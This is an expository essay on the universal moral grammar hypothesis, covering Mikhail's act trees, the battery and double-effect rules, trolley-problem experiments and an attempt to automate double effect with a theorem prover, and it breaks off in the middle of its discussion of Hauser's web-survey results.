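# The universal moral grammar hypothesis and whether moral competence generalizes from finite data

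## What does it mean to say that morality has a grammar?

According to the universal moral grammar hypothesis, people judge right and wrong by a system of mostly unconscious rules, much as speakers judge whether sentences are grammatical. Its proponents hold that children can acquire this system from limited experience because part of its structure is innate. The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser did most of the work of developing the hypothesis, beginning in the late 1990s. They started from a comparison between morality and grammar that the political philosopher John Rawls drew in 1971, and they took their concepts from Noam Chomsky's linguistics.

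### Grammar in the linguist's sense

An English speaker will accept "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but reject "Frank is more foolish than Joe's," though they have probably never met either sentence. If asked what is wrong with the second one, they usually say that it just sounds bad. Hauser, Young and Cushman use this pair in their 2008 chapter, *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, to show how much people know about their language without being able to state it. They propose that the contracted "'s" is too small a unit of sound to stand alone, so another word has to follow it. That rule isn't quite right, because "Do you know where Frank's today?" is also bad even though a word follows the "'s." Linguists have to work hard to find the real rule, although ordinary speakers follow it all the time.

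English speakers recognize "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as well formed, even though it is meaningless and nobody had said it before Chomsky made it up. So they can't be judging grammar by whether a sentence is familiar or meaningful. Chomsky proposed that speakers have a generative grammar, a finite set of rules that produces all the well-formed sentences of their language and no others. A finite set of rules can produce an unlimited number of sentences if some of the rules apply to their own output. For example, if an English sentence can consist of a subject, a verb like "thinks" and another sentence, then "John left" yields "Mary thinks John left," which yields "Ann thinks Mary thinks John left," and so on without limit.

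Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Performance also depends on the speaker's circumstances, and Hauser and colleagues give the examples of being tired, quarreling with a lover, and facing a stadium full of people. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, the rat died), but hardly anyone can follow it on first hearing. Linguists attribute this difficulty to short-term memory rather than to the grammar. A theorist could dismiss any awkward judgment in the same way, so the claim that a judgment is a performance error needs separate evidence, for instance that people accept the rat sentence once they have pencil and paper.

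Newborns do not know English or Japanese, but something in their starting state lets them learn either one, while a cat raised in the same house learns neither. Universal grammar is the linguist's theory of that starting state. In the version that Hauser and colleagues describe, it consists of principles that hold in every language and parameters, which work like switches with a few settings. For example, the verb comes before its object in English and after it in Japanese. What the child hears sets the switches. The principles make learning easier by ruling out most conceivable languages in advance, which also means that no human language can violate them.

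The main reason to believe that children start with anything so specific is an argument from the poverty of the stimulus, meaning the gap between what a child hears and what the child comes to know. With contraction, for example, a child hears "Frank is foolish" and "Frank's foolish," "Joe is here" and "Joe's here." Everything the child hears fits both the restricted rule that adults follow and a rule that "is" may shrink wherever it occurs. Correction could show the child which rule is right, but nobody teaches children the exceptions, and according to Hauser and colleagues, young children never contract the verb in the wrong place, so there are no errors to correct. They conclude that something in the child must have favored the restricted rule from the outset.

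The poverty of the stimulus argument is still disputed. A learner might notice that the contraction "'s" never appears at the end of a sentence and treat its absence as evidence, which would make the stimulus less poor than it looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* devotes separate sections to empiricist responses and empiricist alternatives, and calls the bare question of whether language is innate "somewhat ill-posed" because "language" covers so many different phenomena.

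Any learner who goes beyond the data has to prefer some of the generalizations that fit the data over others, and whatever produces this preference is the learner's inductive bias. Contraction shows, at most, that children have an inductive bias that favors the right rule. The bias might be knowledge specific to language, as linguists usually want to conclude, or it might come from how people remember and sort things in general. The same choice comes up with morality. Moral nativists hold that some specifically moral structure is innate, while empiricists hold that general learning abilities suffice.

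### From sentences to acts

The moral counterpart of the contraction example is a pair of stories in which a runaway train is about to kill five people on the track ahead. In Bystander, a person standing next to a switch can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to throw a heavy person off a bridge into the train's path. Most people say that turning the train is permissible and that throwing the person is not. Both cases weigh one death against five, so a rule that only counted lives would give the same verdict in each.

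Philosophers have argued over what makes the difference since Philippa Foot posed the original problem in 1967. One candidate is the principle of double effect, under which a harm that would be wrong as a means may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a greater good. The rescue in Bystander would work just as well if the side track were empty, whereas the rescue in Footbridge depends on the body of the person thrown. Another difference is that throwing someone off a bridge is battery, which in law means harmful or offensive contact without consent. Mikhail uses both ideas in the formal rules he proposes.

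Most people who give the two verdicts have never heard of double effect. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, a one-page summary of a conference poster, distinguished a person's operative principles, which produce the judgments, from the person's express principles, which the person states to justify or explain them. In three experiments, they asked a total of 125 men and women, aged 18 to 60, whether various acts were permissible. Men and women largely agreed in their verdicts. Their explanations varied widely, and they consistently failed to state the principles that would have accounted for their verdicts. Many seemed puzzled when a small change of wording reversed their intuition.

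The summary contains no percentages, so it is weak evidence of how strong the agreement was. It is better evidence for the narrower point that people's stated reasons are a poor guide to how they judge. That point went against the leading psychology of moral development, in which Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had traced children's moral growth largely through the reasons children gave. Hauser and colleagues compare this approach to studying contraction by asking a child why we can't say "Where Frank's?" They also compare operative knowledge to the skill of a baseball player who runs to where a fly ball will land. The player's brain is computing something, but we shouldn't expect to find it in what the player can say about parabolas.

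Mikhail and colleagues adapted three of Chomsky's questions about language to morality, asking what constitutes moral knowledge, how people acquire it, and how they use it.

A moral grammar is the mature and largely unconscious system of rules and concepts by which a person classifies acts as permissible, obligatory or forbidden. Its rules must apply to the person's mental representation of an act, since two descriptions of the same act can have no words in common. Universal moral grammar is the hypothesized innate starting state from which this system grows with experience. A theory of moral performance explains how people use their moral knowledge, and that use also depends on memory, attention and other factors. Mikhail calls the knowledge itself moral competence. Dwyer uses the term more broadly, for a set of abilities that includes assigning praise and blame and perhaps resisting temptation.

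### Two arguments, one of which can stand alone

Mikhail later named the two main arguments for the hypothesis. One of them, the argument for moral grammar, is an inference from the range of people's judgments to rules. People can judge acts they have never seen or heard of, and there is no limit to how many such acts one could describe to them. Nobody can have stored a verdict for each, so the mind must contain a limited set of rules and concepts that yields verdicts on an unlimited number of cases.

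This idea is much older than modern linguistics. *The Basic Elements of Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (Mikhail, 2011) opens with David Hume's remark that the number of our duties is "in a manner, infinite." Hume concluded that it would be absurd to suppose a separate original instinct behind every moral sentiment. Hauser and colleagues compare a mother who hits her three-year-old for no reason with a three-year-old who hits his mother for no reason. The two events have the same parts, but people judge them very differently because the roles are reversed. On their account, people therefore remember principles with open slots for the agent, the intention, the act, the person affected and the consequence, and fill those slots anew for each case.

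The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus is a case for innateness based on how people acquire these rules. Its earliest and shortest version, in the 1998 summary, begins with the claim that some operative principles are inaccessible to consciousness, so one generation cannot teach them explicitly to the next. Mikhail and colleagues then propose that these principles develop out of an innate cognitive faculty.

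The fact that nobody explicitly teaches children a moral rule does not show that the rule is innate. People pick up a regional accent, or how close to stand to a stranger, without explicit teaching, and no one thinks accents are innate. The argument also needs the premise that everything the child sees and hears, including scolding, praise and stories, is not enough to determine the rule. That is an empirical claim, and settling it would take a precise statement of the rule and a record of what children experience.

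Dwyer gave a fuller version in a 1999 paper, "Moral Competence," and the blog Mixing Memory (2004) quotes its central passage. Children face what Dwyer called a "barrage of parental imperatives and evaluations," and somehow they extract distinctly moral rules from it. Their mature abilities go beyond that environment in both content and scope, yet seem to develop across the whole species. Dwyer argued that an appeal to explicit moral instruction explains very little unless someone explains in detail how the extraction works. The blogger thought the likeness to Chomsky's argument was limited. But the passage begins with the word "absent," which makes Dwyer's argument a challenge to anyone who believes that instruction is enough. A good account of how children learn moral rules from their parents' imperatives and evaluations would meet that challenge.

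The argument for moral grammar can succeed even if the argument from the poverty of the stimulus fails. A child who has learned to add by carrying digits can add two numbers that no one has added before, so the child must have a finite procedure with unlimited reach, but the child learned that procedure at school. Morality might likewise have real rules that extend to new cases and are learned in an ordinary way. If people instead judge new cases without anything that deserves to be called rules, as some critics maintain, then there is no moral grammar whose acquisition needs explaining, and the argument from the poverty of the stimulus would have to be about some other piece of moral knowledge.

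### From Rawls to Hauser

In section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls compared describing our sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical. The linguist's task is to find clearly stated principles that draw the same distinctions as the speaker does. This takes theoretical constructions that go far beyond the rules people can recite, and Rawls presumed that moral philosophy was in a similar position. He saw no reason to assume that familiar precepts would capture the sense of justice, or that one could derive it from "the more obvious learning principles." That last phrase allows for innateness but doesn't assert it. Rawls mainly wanted a method for moral theory. Chomsky went further in lectures published in 1988, suggesting that a child's surroundings are too impoverished to supply a moral system in its full richness, just as they are for language.

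Dwyer's 1999 paper turned these remarks into a research proposal. Mikhail's dissertation followed in 2000. His short 2007 article gave the hypothesis its standard statement, and his book, *Elements of Moral Cognition*, appeared in 2011. Hauser's *Moral Minds* (2006) brought the idea to a general audience and added evidence from animals, infants and patients with brain damage. The program has continued in works such as *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (2023) by the legal theorist Matthias Mahlmann, which keeps both the distinction between competence and performance and the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

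The three founders share what they call the linguistic analogy, the proposal to study moral judgment with the questions and concepts of Chomsky's linguistics. Their theories differ somewhat, so evidence against one may not count against another.

Mikhail makes the most definite claims about what is innate. Mikhail (2007) holds that some core attributes of the moral grammar are innate, meaning that the structure of the mind largely fixes their character in advance, although experience still has to trigger and shape them. The rules he has in mind resemble those of criminal and tort law, and they include a version of double effect. Dwyer is more cautious. *Mind Your Morals* (Dwyer 2008), a review of Hauser's book, describes the moral faculty as a structure of constraints on which moralities a child can acquire and on which evaluations the child can then attach to which parts of the world. On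 this view, principles as familiar as double effect are far too coarse to be innate, and it would be odd if people could recognize the principles that really govern their moral faculty. Dwyer cites Hauser's book as agreeing that double effect is too coarse.

Mikhail emphasizes what cultures have in common, above all their prohibitions on killing and other kinds of aggression. Dwyer holds that upbringing and society influence the content of a child's moral judgments but do not determine the capacity to make them. Hauser borrows the idea of parameters from linguistics to explain how every society can have rules about killing but set the exceptions differently. Hauser and colleagues mention societies in which a wife's relatives are expected to kill her for adultery, and the historical American South, where the husband was expected to kill her to restore honor. In linguistics, a parameter has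 a few possible settings, and the theory excludes everything else. Hauser and colleagues do not list the moral parameters, and if a theorist may add a new one for every custom, the theory excludes nothing.

They also disagree about emotion. Hauser and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of their view. In the strong version, an unconscious analysis of causes, intentions and consequences produces the verdict by itself, and any emotion comes afterward, as part of performance. A person whose emotional circuits were turned off would still judge normally but would behave badly. The weak version requires only that such an analysis come first, and allows emotion or conscious reasoning to produce the verdict from it. Hardly anyone would deny the weak version, as Hauser and colleagues more or less admit, so the strong version is the riskier claim. Dwyer thinks that certain emotions may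 be among the capacities that judging requires, for instance to recognize something as a harm. Mikhail's structural descriptions, the mental representations to which the rules apply, consist of causes, ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery, and do not include feelings.

*The Linguistic Analogy*, a later joint statement by Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser (2010), makes two predictions. The first is that moral judgment works on structured representations of acts and events, including who did what and how it turned out. The second is that everyday moral judgments come from a dedicated moral faculty and are largely immune to context. The first follows naturally from the argument for moral grammar, but the second goes well beyond it. A mind could apply rules to structured representations using fairly general mechanisms, and context could still easily sway its judgments.

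Hauser and colleagues point to one way morality may differ from language. Knowing the abstract principles of syntax doesn't change how anyone talks, even linguists. But someone who learns that their moral verdicts follow the doctrine of double effect can start applying it deliberately, or decide that it is a bad principle and try to stop. This makes the operative principles harder to study in people who have read moral philosophy. It also means that people might be able to revise their moral grammar, if they have one, in a way that they can't revise the grammar of English.

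In his 2007 article, Mikhail argued that evidence from child development, the vocabulary of different languages, comparative law and brain imaging together provided "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty, though he conceded that none of it was conclusive. That was a fair assessment of a young theory, and much of the later debate has been about whether the evidence provides even modest support.

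A person growing up sees a limited number of wrongs and hears a limited number of verdicts on them, then judges cases that no one around them ever discussed. Do human beings show that moral judgment can generalize from finite experience to new cases, and if so, what makes this possible? These questions underlie the universal moral grammar hypothesis, but they would remain even if it were false.

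## How would a moral grammar turn a story into a verdict?

Mikhail has written the rules down in more detail than the other founders. His 2007 article sketches the model, and *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, chapter 6 of his book (Mikhail 2011), develops it over nearly sixty pages. The chapter quotes the jurist Savigny, who admired the Roman lawyers because they "calculate with their notions." Mikhail thinks ordinary people do much the same without noticing.

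In this model, someone who hears a story would first have to use conversion rules to turn its words into a structural description, a mental representation of the acts in the story. They would then apply deontic rules to that description to determine which acts are permissible, obligatory or forbidden.

Mikhail follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who thought that a theory of perception should begin with what the brain has to compute and only then ask how the neurons do it. So the steps below are in a primarily logical order, since each depends on the result of the one before. A brain might overlap them or take shortcuts.

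### The deontic rules

Deontic logic has symbols for the three verdicts. Let F(A) mean that an act A is forbidden, P(A) that it is permissible and O(A) that it is obligatory, and let ¬ mean "not," so that ¬A is refraining from the act. Two of the verdicts then follow from the remaining one:

- P(A) ↔ ¬F(A): an act is permissible if and only if it is not forbidden.
- O(A) ↔ F(¬A): an act is obligatory if and only if refraining from it is forbidden.

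Mikhail starts from what is forbidden and derives permissions and obligations from that, as the philosopher Demont explains in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (2013). This keeps the grammar small, because it only has to contain prohibitions and their exceptions. It also means that anything the rules do not forbid is allowed by default. A high-security laboratory, for example, has the opposite default, since you may touch only what someone has cleared you to touch.

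The usual verdict on Bystander is that turning the train is permissible. Under these definitions, that doesn't mean anyone has to turn it. Turning it would be obligatory only if refraining were forbidden, which would require another rule, such as a duty to rescue people in danger.

Mikhail explains the basic trolley cases with two deontic rules. One of them, the prohibition of intentional battery, forbids a person to commit battery purposely or knowingly. The person at the switch in Bystander has nothing against the man on the side track but knows that the train will hit him, so turning the train is battery committed knowingly and needs a justification.

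The principle of double effect can supply one. In Mikhail's version, an act that would otherwise be prohibited, and that has both good and bad effects, may be permissible if it meets all of these conditions:

- The agent does not directly intend the prohibited act itself, such as the battery.
- The agent directly intends the good effects and does not directly intend the bad ones.
- The good effects outweigh the bad effects.
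- No morally preferable alternative is available.

People directly intend their ends and the means they choose to reach them, but not side effects, even those they are certain will happen. In cases where battery is the only possible wrong, the two rules together forbid an act if and only if it involves battery and double effect does not justify it. In symbols, this is F(A) ↔ B(A) ∧ ¬D(A), where F(A) means that act A is forbidden, B(A) that it involves battery, and D(A) that it meets the four conditions of double effect.

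### From the words to the battery

In Mikhail's Bystander story, a man named Hank stands at the switch. In his Footbridge story, a man named Ian could throw another man. In both stories, the man who would die has his back turned. Neither story contains the word "battery", any mention of consent, or any description of what Hank or Ian wants, so the reader has to supply all of that.

The reader starts by collecting the descriptions of what the agent would be doing. By pulling a lever once, Hank would be throwing a switch, turning a train, killing one man and preventing the train from killing five others. Ian would be throwing a man, killing him and preventing the train from killing the five.

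These descriptions then go in chronological order, which is not always the order of the sentences. *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), Mikhail's slides for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania Law School, contains a timeline for each case. Hank throws the switch at t(0). The train turns at t(+n), and the five are out of danger at that same moment. The train hits the man on the side track at t(+n+o), and he dies at t(+n+o+p). The letters in parentheses stand for intervals whose length doesn't matter. Ian has to take hold of the man at t(−m) before he can throw him at t(0). The train hits the man at t(+n), and the five are safe only after that, at t(+n+o).

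The five are saved before the collision in Bystander but after it in Footbridge. A cause can't come later than its effect, so the collision in Bystander can't be what saves them.

The reader builds the causal chain by unpacking the verbs. To kill someone is to cause them to die, and to turn a train is to cause it to go another way. This brings out events the story doesn't mention. A train can hardly kill a man without hitting him, so the reader adds a collision to Bystander. The reader also adds the moment when Ian's hands touch the man.

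Marking the effects as good or bad takes only two rules. A death is a bad effect, and preventing a bad effect is a good one.

The chain of causes still doesn't settle what Hank is trying to do. It would be the same if he hated the man on the side track, threw the switch to be rid of him and didn't care about the five. Mikhail's conversion rule for intentions is a presumption of innocence. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the reader assumes that the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one. The good effect is then the end, whatever lies on the causal path to it is a means, and whatever branches off that path is a side effect.

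In the last step, the reader looks for battery, which is harmful contact with a person who has not agreed to it, and marks where it occurs. Hank's side track has one such contact, which is not on the path to the rescue. Ian's path to the rescue has three, because he touches the man, throws him and causes the train to hit him.

The deontic rules can now produce a verdict. Both men commit battery. Hank's is a side effect, five lives outweigh one, and he has no better option, so the principle of double effect justifies his act. Ian's batteries are his means of saving lives, so his act fails the first condition of the principle, however many lives it saves.

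### The act trees and how to test them

The result is an act tree, a diagram of everything the agent does in a single piece of behavior. The trees below use the labels and times from Mikhail's slides, with slight rewording. Each tree starts with the earliest act at the bottom, and its main line runs up to the end.

```
BYSTANDER

preventing the train from killing the five, t(+n)           END
|
|        killing the man (homicide), t(+n+o+p)              SIDE EFFECT
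|        |
|        making the train hit the man (battery), t(+n+o)    SIDE EFFECT
|        |
turning the train, t(+n)                                    MEANS
|
throwing the switch, t(0)                                   MEANS
```

```
FOOTBRIDGE

preventing the train from killing the five, t(+n+o)         END
|
|        killing the man (homicide), t(+n+p)                SIDE EFFECT
|        |
making the train hit the man (battery), t(+n)               MEANS
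|
throwing the man (battery), t(0)                            MEANS
|
touching the man (battery), t(-m)                           MEANS
```

Ordinary English provides two tests of whether a tree is right. One uses the word "by." Hank saves the five by turning the train, and he turns the train by throwing the switch. It sounds wrong to say that he throws the switch by turning the train. So we can use "by" to work out which act sits above which. But the test can't separate means from side effects, because Hank also kills the man by turning the train, and that death is a side effect.

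The phrase "in order to" can separate them. Hank throws the switch in order to turn the train, and turns the train in order to save the five. He does not turn the train in order to hit the man, but Ian throws the man in order to make the train hit him.

Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, turned linguistic probes of this kind into a research method. They drew act trees for two classic dilemmas, used the trees to predict how people would answer the probes, and found that the answers supported the trees. The trees had not predicted some of the answers, and the team looked for explanations in three further studies. The probes are useful because verdicts alone are poor evidence for a structural description. Many different representations could lead someone to say "forbidden," but far fewer would also lead to the right answers about "by" and "in order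 to."

In the Footbridge tree, the man's death is, oddly, a side effect. His body stops the train, and the five would be just as safe if he survived the collision. A rule against using a death as a means would therefore not prohibit Ian's act, because his plan doesn't require anyone to die. Philosophers have long worried about double effect for this reason. Mikhail avoids the problem by making battery the prohibited means, which covers Ian's act because he needs the train to hit the man.

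### What counts as battery?

A lot now depends on the definition of battery, and Mikhail has had to correct his own. In his dissertation and other early work, he relied on a short formula from a legal treatise by William Prosser, on which battery is contact with a person that is neither permitted nor privileged. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, a draft paper, conceded that this was incomplete. It left out that the contact has to be harmful, and that it has to come from something the person voluntarily did, as opposed to something they failed to do. His fuller definition, based on a 1935 summary of American law, has five elements:

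harmful battery = act + harmful or offensive intent + harmful contact + no consent + no privilege

"Privilege" here means a legal justification such as self-defense. If the definition of battery includes the absence of a justification, the model becomes circular. The reader must identify a battery before asking whether double effect justifies it, but can't identify one without already knowing that nothing justifies it. A 1965 revision of the same legal summary avoids this problem by keeping only act, intent and harmful contact in the definition and moving consent and privilege to separate sections on defenses. Mikhail interprets this as separating a wrong at first sight from the excuses for it. He suggests that other animals might share our sense of the wrong, while the excuses might be uniquely human.

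Mikhail also applies the concept of battery beyond trolley problems. In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues put 25 "personal" moral dilemmas to people in a brain scanner and concluded that emotion drives judgments about such cases. Mikhail analyzed the dilemmas as a lawyer would and found that 22 of them describe purposeful battery, intentional homicide or both. In his view, people find these stories upsetting because they have already classified the acts as violent wrongs. The brain scans don't settle whether the emotion or the classification comes first, but his analysis does show that a single concept from the model covers much of what moral psychologists had been studying under other names.

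Demont asks how people acquire this concept. The definition in Mikhail's book refers to a person's "express, implied or hypothetical consent," and Demont finds it hard to imagine how anyone could verify that a child tacitly grasps that. If people instead picked the concept up from the society around them, a central piece of the grammar would come from outside, and Mikhail would have to explain how it became part of the grammar.

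I think the objection is weaker than it looks as far as the verdicts of adults are concerned.

A linguist can describe English contraction in terms that no child has heard, and the lawyers' wording could likewise describe a distinction that people draw without putting it into words. The definition's complexity is a stronger objection to innateness, because the more elements the definition needs, the more a nativist has to claim is innate, and Mikhail's corrections have made it longer.

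### The presumption of innocence, tested

For years, the presumption that agents intend the good effect was only an assumption, which other theorists of moral judgment tended to make without stating it. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie tested it on 169 adults in *Presumed Innocent?* (2018). Everyone read about a man who throws a switch, saving five people and killing one. Some also read that he meant to save the five, and others that he meant to kill the one. The remaining 60 learned nothing about his intentions.

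Of those 60, 59 (98.3%) said that he threw the switch to save the five, as did 98.1% of the people who had read that this was his intention. The two groups also had similar views on whether he was permitted to do it, with 71.7% of those who had read nothing about his intention saying yes, compared with 77.8% of those who had read that it was good.

A reader could reach the same answer without presuming good intentions. Someone who wanted deaths could have left the switch alone and let the train kill five people, so throwing it is evidence of a decent motive. To address this problem, Levine and colleagues wrote a second set of stories in which the switch saves one person and kills five. They concluded from their experiments that both adults and preschool children do presume good intentions.

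The group that read about the bad intention fits the model less well. Under double effect, a man who throws the switch in order to kill someone acts impermissibly, no matter how many people he saves. Yet 27 of the 55 people in this group (49.1%) called it permissible. Some of them may not have believed in the bad motive, since 18 of the 55 insisted that he was trying to save the five. But even if all 18 answered "permissible," another nine people accepted that he wanted the man dead and still called the act permissible. Perhaps they were judging the act rather than the man. If so, intentions matter less to some people's verdicts than Mikhail's rules imply.

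Demont objects to the presumption for a different reason. He argues that if people pursue good and avoid evil by innate instinct, then a wrongdoer has defective instincts and needs treatment, not punishment. But the presumption concerns how an observer interprets other people, not the instincts of the people being judged. Evidence can also overturn it, so someone who assumes that strangers mean well can still recognize a murderer.

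### Six trolley cases

Bystander and Footbridge differ in so many ways that almost any theory can explain why people judge them differently. Mikhail therefore wrote further cases that change fewer things at a time, and Box 4 of his 2007 article gives results for six of them. Batteries in the table are counted as in the Footbridge tree, where touching, throwing and the collision each count as one battery.

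| Case | What the agent would do | Batteries used as means | Share answering "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Throw a man off a bridge into the train's path | 3 | 10% |
| Drop Man | Throw a switch that drops a man from a bridge into the train's path | 2 | 37% |
| Loop Track | Turn the train onto a loop, where a man's body will slow it down | 1 | 48% |
| Man-in-Front | Turn the train onto a loop, where a heavy object will slow it down; a man is standing in front of the object | 0 | 62% |
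| Collapse Bridge | Throw a switch that collapses a bridge into the train's path; a man is standing on the bridge | 0 | 68% |
| Bystander | Turn the train onto a side track where a man is standing | 0 | 90% |

In Footbridge, Drop Man and Loop Track, the agent needs the man's body to stop or slow the train, and fewer than half of the participants answered "permissible." In the other three cases, the agent would be just as successful if the man weren't there, and more than half answered "permissible." These results match the principle of double effect in all six cases, though only narrowly in Loop Track.

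The most telling comparison is between Drop Man and Collapse Bridge. In both, the agent throws a switch, without touching anyone, and a man on a bridge falls in front of a train. The share answering "permissible" is 37% in Drop Man, where the man stops the train, and 68% in Collapse Bridge, where the bridge stops it. Loop Track and Man-in-Front are an even closer pair, but the gap between them is only 14 points. Later experimenters have disagreed about whether the loop case makes any difference.

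The theory classifies all six cases correctly, but this is only mildly encouraging. Mikhail already had Footbridge and Bystander to explain, so only the other four cases can count as a test. There are six ways to choose which two of those four are less acceptable, so a random choice would be right one time in six.

Mikhail uses the number of batteries to explain the finer order of the percentages. Three batteries go with 10%, two with 37% and one with 48%, and the cases without any have higher percentages. The deontic rules don't predict this pattern. A single battery used as a means is enough to fail the first condition of double effect, so the rules return "forbidden" whether there is one battery or three. Mikhail fitted the explanation to the percentages after he had them.

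It also doesn't explain the differences within the upper half of the table. Man-in-Front, Collapse Bridge and Bystander all have zero batteries as means, yet they range from 62% to 90%, a bigger gap than the one between Drop Man and Loop Track. Counting batteries that occur as side effects doesn't help. The man on the collapsing bridge suffers a fall as well as a collision, so Collapse Bridge should score lower than Man-in-Front, but it scores slightly higher.

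One could defend the count by treating it as part of moral performance. Readers may be more likely to notice that someone is using a man's body if they have three chances to notice it rather than one. On that account, the people who answered "permissible" in Loop Track have the same rule as everyone else but missed the battery. That might be true, but like the claim that a sentence is hard because of memory, it needs separate evidence. One test would be to ask people the "in order to" questions about Loop Track and check whether those who permit the act also deny that the agent turned the train in order to hit the man.

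Mikhail called these data preliminary. The early comparison of Bystander and Footbridge on his slides had 40 participants. If Drop Man and Loop Track had 20 participants each, the 11-point difference between them would amount to about two people.

### What the rules take for granted

The model covers less of moral judgment than the word "grammar" might suggest. In the model, the reader presumes innocence when there is no evidence about motives. When there is some, such as an old grudge or a grin, the reader interprets it using general abilities for understanding other people, and the model takes that interpretation as input. Some psychologists think that people interpret such evidence by weighing probabilities.

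The same goes for deciding whether the good effects outweigh the bad. Comparing five deaths with one is easy because the harms are of the same kind, but the four conditions don't determine whether saving a village's only well outweighs breaking a stranger's leg. Judging whether there is a better alternative also takes some imagination and a fair amount of knowledge about trains. People who share every one of Mikhail's rules can therefore still disagree about many cases.

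Demont sees a deeper gap in that labeling a death as bad doesn't yet tell anyone what they ought to do. In Mikhail's derivation, the "ought" comes in only at the end, with the prohibited wrongs. That's correct, but it isn't a serious defect in a theory of how people judge. Every system of rules has to get its prohibitions from somewhere, and a psychologist can use the model to describe a prohibition that people follow, though not to determine whether they are right to follow it.

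### Double effect as a computer program

If the rules are as explicit as Mikhail intends, a computer should be able to apply them. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) considered his treatment one of the first careful ones but found it "not amenable to automation." They mention two earlier projects that had produced working programs, one by Berreby and colleagues and one by Pereira and Saptawijaya, but object that the logic underlying both is too weak to handle what an agent knows, believes and intends.

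They wrote double effect as a set of conditions that a theorem prover can check:

- F1: the action is not forbidden.
- F2: its total benefit, minus the harm, is greater than some threshold.
- F3: the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good effect.

They also proposed a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in such a situation at all, but left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

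Their test cases were small versions of Bystander and Footbridge with two people on the main track instead of five. Each death counted as −1, everything else as 0, and the threshold was 0.5. The program needed 39 logical formulas to describe the switch case and 38 for the push. Simulating each action took about a second, and the remaining checks on both cases took about another second. Both actions passed F1 and F3, but only the switch passed F4. The program therefore classified the switch as permissible and the push as impermissible, which matches most people's judgments.

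To decide whether something is a means, the program deletes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, and checks whether the good effect still follows. The two people still survive without the man on the side track, but not without the man on the bridge. Because the program removes the whole man and not only his death, it also avoids the problem that Ian doesn't strictly need the man to die. The test is crude, though. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example of hitting a window with a bat, no window breaks once the bat and the window are removed, but that's partly because there is no window. They describe the definition as good enough for a first attempt.

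This program doesn't use the concept of battery. Pushing a man off a bridge passes its check for forbidden actions and fails only because his death counts as a means. So the program shows that a computer can apply double effect, but it doesn't implement Mikhail's grammar, in which the push is already a wrong before double effect is considered.

Demont doubts that a computational theory could ever match a person's moral intuitions, since there is no general method for telling in advance whether a computation will finish. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect related difficulties as their logic gets more complicated. But this theorem is about computations in general, and checking a short list of conditions against a tree with five or six nodes always finishes.

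The more important limit is how much the programmers supplied by hand. They gave the program the tracks, the positions of the people, the value of a life, and an obligation to save the two people, from which it derived the intention to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say such information can't be left out. They imagine two self-driving cars that each swerve into a dog to avoid a human, one of which has learned to enjoy killing dogs. The actions and results are the same, but only one car complies with double effect, and nobody could tell which without knowing their intentions.

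In Mikhail's terms, the programmers did most of the conversion themselves. The program did not have to read a story, infer that a train can't kill a man without touching him, or infer what someone standing next to a switch was trying to do.

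## What do the trolley experiments show?

Mikhail tested six cases on small groups. Hauser's group at Harvard put similar cases to thousands of people over the internet, and the results became the best-known experimental evidence for a moral grammar. Supporters use them to argue that moral judgments follow a pattern, that people can't state this pattern, and that a rule of double effect causes it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A pattern can have many causes, and people may be unable to explain a judgment because they never followed a rule.

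### Thousands of answers to four cases

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues analyzed answers from about 5,000 people who visited Harvard's Moral Sense Test website between September 2003 and January 2004. They came from 120 countries, but all answered in English and most were American. Each judged three dilemmas and one control story with an obvious answer, such as whether a driver may turn a train onto an empty track to save five people. The researchers excluded the 2.7% who failed the control.

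Two of the dilemmas were versions of Bystander and Footbridge. In one, Denise, a passenger, can turn the train, and in the other, Frank can shove a man off the bridge. Hauser and colleagues counted only each person's answer to the first dilemma they saw, so that no earlier case could influence it. Of those who saw Denise's case first, 89% said she was permitted to turn the train, and of those who saw Frank's first, 11% said he was permitted to shove the man.

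They then divided these 2,646 people by nationality, ethnicity, religion, education, age, gender and exposure to moral philosophy. All 36 groups that were large enough to test judged Denise's act more acceptable than Frank's. Between 73% and 93% of each group approved of Denise's act, except among the 18 Native Americans, of whom 40% approved. The published approval figures for Frank's act range from 0% to 33%, except for figures of 90% among men and among the 20 Muslims. Both look like misprints for 9%, since only 11% of the whole sample approved and Hauser and colleagues report that every group judged Denise's act more acceptable. The pattern is clear within this sample, but people who choose to take a morality test in English are not a cross-section of humanity, and samples from outside the West need separate treatment.

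It is much less clear what people were responding to. Frank uses the man as a means, but he also touches him and puts him in danger he wasn't in before. Hauser and colleagues therefore included Loop Track and Man-in-Front from Mikhail's set, which differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect. In Loop Track, Ned needs a man's body to slow the train, while in Man-in-Front, Oscar needs only the heavy object behind the man. Of the people asked, 56% approved of Ned's action and 72% approved of Oscar's, and the difference appeared in all 16 groups that were large enough to test.

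So the distinction between means and side effects made a difference of 16 points, compared with 78 points between Denise and Frank. Hauser and colleagues calculated that a study would need 22 people for a 95% chance of detecting the large difference, and 391 for the small one. Most people who judged Ned's case first said that he could turn the train, but Mikhail's deontic rules forbid it because Ned needs the train to hit the man.

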